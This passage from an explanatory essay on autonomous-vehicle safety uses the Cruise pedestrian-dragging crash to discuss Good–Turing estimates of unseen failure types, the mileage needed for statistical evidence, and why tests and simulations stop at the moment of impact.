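In the top row, finer sorting creates known categories that are rarer than the unseen one, and finding them takes most of the samples. In the bottom row, the unseen category is so rare that the number of known categories hardly affects how many samples are needed.

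These figures are approximate because the researchers ran far fewer simulations than their own accuracy target required. They also balanced the data so that lane changes were as common as staying in lane, which means the proportions don't match real traffic. Even so, their training set of 9,841 scenarios would be large enough for only one of the nine cases in the table.

A collision is much rarer than any category in the table. Each highD scenario in the study lasts three seconds. If a robotaxi averages 15 mph and touches something every 50,000 miles, as assumed earlier, only one three-second segment in 4 million (0.000025%) contains a contact. Contacts with people are rarer still.

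Good–Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the samples already collected to estimate the chance that the next one belongs to an unseen category. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) explain in *Blind-Spot Mass* that this chance is roughly the number of categories seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. This is because a sample set aside at random would be new to the rest of the collection only if it were the only one in its category.

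Cruise's roughly 600,000 driverless miles up to December 2022 would include 12 contacts at the assumed rate. Suppose seven were with other vehicles, three with traffic cones, one with a pedestrian and one with a cyclist. Four of the vehicles hit the rear of the car, and the other three hit the front, the left and the right. All the cones were in front. The estimate then depends on how the analyst sorts the contacts:

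| Categories | Seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next contact is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| All contacts together | 0 | 0% |
| By what the car touched | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| By what it touched and on which side | 5 of 12 | 42% |

Twelve samples are too few for a reliable estimate, but the same thing happens with larger collections. An analyst who puts all collisions in one category will find nothing new in them. None of these three sorting methods records what the car did next.

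Pal and colleagues found a similar effect in data unrelated to driving, recorded by motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, many of them with little data. With still finer sorting, about 95% of the recordings belonged to states with fewer than five examples. A small set of hospital records gave about the same figure. The researchers used each state's observed share of the data, which is zero for states that never appeared, so the 95% includes only states with few examples and leaves out unseen ones.

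The paper's formula for overall accuracy does apply to cars. It averages accuracy in well-sampled and poorly sampled states, weighted by how often each occurs. If a car handled 99.99% of situations perfectly and always failed in the remaining 0.01%, the seconds after a collision, it would still score 99.99% overall. The paper also proposes weighting each state by the harm a failure there could cause, which would make such a gap much more visible, but only if someone had thought to include that state.

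### When can a tester stop?

A tester who finds no errors can still use these estimates. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance that the next test exposes an error is then at most the chance that it discovers anything new, since an error would itself be a discovery.

But testers usually check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, which makes an ordinary Good–Turing bound too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound that remains valid however often testers check. The researchers tried it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

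Coding agents are a poor guide to cars, and the number would differ for a system with fewer kinds of failure, but it gives a sense of scale. At one contact every 50,000 miles, a fleet would have to drive about 150 million miles to collect 3,045 contacts. A 10% chance of a new kind of failure would be far too high for a car that may have someone under it.

Two conditions of the method are especially hard to meet after a collision. The first is that the tests have to resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. Li and colleagues let testers choose some tasks more often than they occur in practice and correct for this with weights, so a developer could stage collisions instead of waiting for them. But weighting cannot correct for a kind of collision that the tests never include. Miles driven with a test operator in the car have this problem, as described earlier.

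The record of each test must also contain enough information to identify a failure. If a recording ends at first contact, or if the tester counts every completed pullover as a success, a case where the car drags someone will never be counted as a failure. The statistics could then show a very low chance of unseen failures, no matter how many miles the car had driven.

### What mileage could have shown

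Cruise's recall filing does not explain how the company turned its driving data and simulations into an estimate of one dangerous collision every 10 million to 100 million miles. The tenfold range suggests the estimate was quite uncertain.

If such an event happens once every *M* miles on average, the chance of at least one in *m* miles is 1 − e^(−m/M). So if none has occurred in *m* miles, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about three events per *m* miles.

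| Miles driven | Chance of at least one event, at one per 10 million miles | Chance of at least one event, at one per 100 million miles | What zero events would show (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 6% | 0.6% | Fewer than one per 200,000 miles |
| 5 million | 39% | 5% | Fewer than one per 1.7 million miles |
| 30 million | 95% | 26% | Fewer than one per 10 million miles |
| 300 million | Almost 100% | 95% | Fewer than one per 100 million miles |

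The top two rows are close to Cruise's driverless and total mileage in December 2022. Even if nothing had gone wrong after a collision in all 5 million miles, the true rate could still have been about six times Cruise's higher estimate.

The 950-car fleet in the earlier example would need almost nine years to cover 300 million miles. The developer would probably change the tracking software many times in that period, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

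Miles are also a misleading unit for this hazard, since almost all of them pass without a collision. At the assumed rate, 5 million miles contain about 100 contacts. If the car responded well to all 100, its failure rate per contact would be below about 3%. If only five of those contacts involved a pedestrian or cyclist, five good responses would show only that the failure rate after hitting a person is below 45%.

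Staged tests, such as the 300 dummy runs proposed earlier, get around this because each run includes a contact.

### Why few recordings continue past the impact

Crashes are rare, and the seconds after them are even rarer in driving data because of how people store and use it. A three-second scenario ending when the Cruise car touched the woman would begin just before the Nissan hit her. It would include both collisions but none of the dragging, which started 1.83 seconds later.

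*Finding Critical Scenarios* lists large crash databases from the United States, Germany, China and South Korea as sources for test scenarios. It includes "pre-crash scenario classes", which describe how a collision comes about, among the information researchers use. These classes suit tests of whether a car can avoid a collision, but a test of what the car does afterward has to start from the collision, where the classes end.

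Recorded drives are a limited substitute for new tests even before an impact. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that reusing them is generally equivalent to testing at random, and that each new driving system needs its own test cases. A recording that is demanding for one car may be irrelevant to another that brakes earlier. The problem is worse after a collision, because if the new software hits a pedestrian who was not hit in the original drive, the recording has no data on where she would fall or what the sensors would detect next.

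Simulation can supply the missing seconds after a collision if the run continues past contact. If the run ends at contact and the score counts only collisions, a car that would stay still gets the same score as one that would drag the person. A simulation of the San Francisco collision would have had to run about two seconds past contact to show the car start moving again, and nearly nine to show it stop.

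How realistic the simulated contact has to be depends on what the developer wants to find out:

- **Would the software record the wrong side?** The simulator needs the lidars' blind zone and a person lying close to the bumper with one leg raised. It does not need to model the impact in detail, because the software located the impact from earlier tracks.
- **Would the car set off again?** The simulator also needs the collision protocol and the faulty map, and a signal that triggers collision detection.
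- **When would the car stop?** The simulator has to model how a body under the chassis resists the wheels. If the car passes through the person, the wheel speeds match and the car may continue for its programmed limit of 100 feet.

Cruise could therefore have found the main error even with poor contact physics. A fairly simple simulation could have revealed it if someone had placed a person on the ground and let the run continue. Cruise's tools could apparently represent at least part of this sequence, since the company simulated "comparable circumstances" for its estimate after the crash. The recall filing does not describe how those simulations modeled the contact.

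### A driving model with no collision rule

In some newer designs, one neural network turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. This network may have no separate collision protocol, and so no impact label to get wrong and no table of responses to inspect. It could do better than Cruise's software in some respects. For example, a network that uses every camera image directly might learn to stay still when an image shows a person's legs under the car.

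To learn to stay put after hitting someone, a network that imitates human drivers needs recordings of drivers who did so, and ordinary driving contains very few. It contains vast numbers of cars that stop briefly at lights, crosswalks and stop signs and then set off. A stopped car with an apparently empty road ahead looks much more like one of these routine stops than like a car with someone under it.

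A network can also learn by trial and error in simulation, where the developer rewards good driving and penalizes collisions. If each attempt ends at the collision, the network learns nothing about what to do in the seconds that follow, however large the penalty. The developer would have to continue the attempt after the collision and penalize any movement that further injures the person who was hit.

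This argument is based on how the two training methods work, not on measurements of any company's network, so it identifies a risk but does not show how common the failure is. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the latched hold described earlier outside the network, so that the car stays still whatever path the network proposes. The car must still detect the contact for the hold to work, but the network does not need to have learned what a trapped person looks like.

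### Should injury rates decide?

Some people would object that this approach is impossible to carry out, because nobody can list every rare event on the road, as Hauer and colleagues accept. If a fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until the list is complete could cause more injuries than it prevents. On this view, regulators should judge a fleet by its overall injury rate and count a strange crash as one injury among many. Cruise's chief executive reasoned similarly when he kept the fleet running after the crash.

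The argument is strong for deciding whether a fleet should operate at all. Passing many tests does not justify operating cars that injure more people than the drivers they replace. Injury rates also include harm from causes that nobody thought to test.

But finding a particular defect from an overall rate takes a long time. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, and a defect like Cruise's adds one every 10 million miles, an increase of 10%. Chance alone makes a count of *N* crashes vary by about √*N*. For the increase to be twice that variation, the fleet needs about 400 crashes, or 400 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven half that distance by February 2026. At Cruise's lower estimate, the increase is 1%, and the fleet would need about 40 billion miles. Counting only the most severe injuries would reveal the defect sooner, because the normal count would be lower, but still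 only after people had been hurt.

Calling the hazard a rare case is also misleading. The exact chain of events in San Francisco was very unusual, but a car needs a safe response after any collision, and developers can expect collisions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls safety-relevant incidents inevitable for automated vehicles on real roads, and Koopman considers another major robotaxi crash inevitable. The Zoox crash supports this broader description of the hazard because it involved neither a second vehicle nor a pullover.

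This reply has limits too, because a developer can know that a phase will occur without knowing everything that can happen in it. People can end up around a car in positions that no test includes. The developer needs to list the phase and the decision the car must make in it, then choose a response that is safe even when the details are unfamiliar. The day after the crash, Cruise's managers could not have worked out from the company's overall safety record whether the next car to hit a pedestrian would stay where it stopped.
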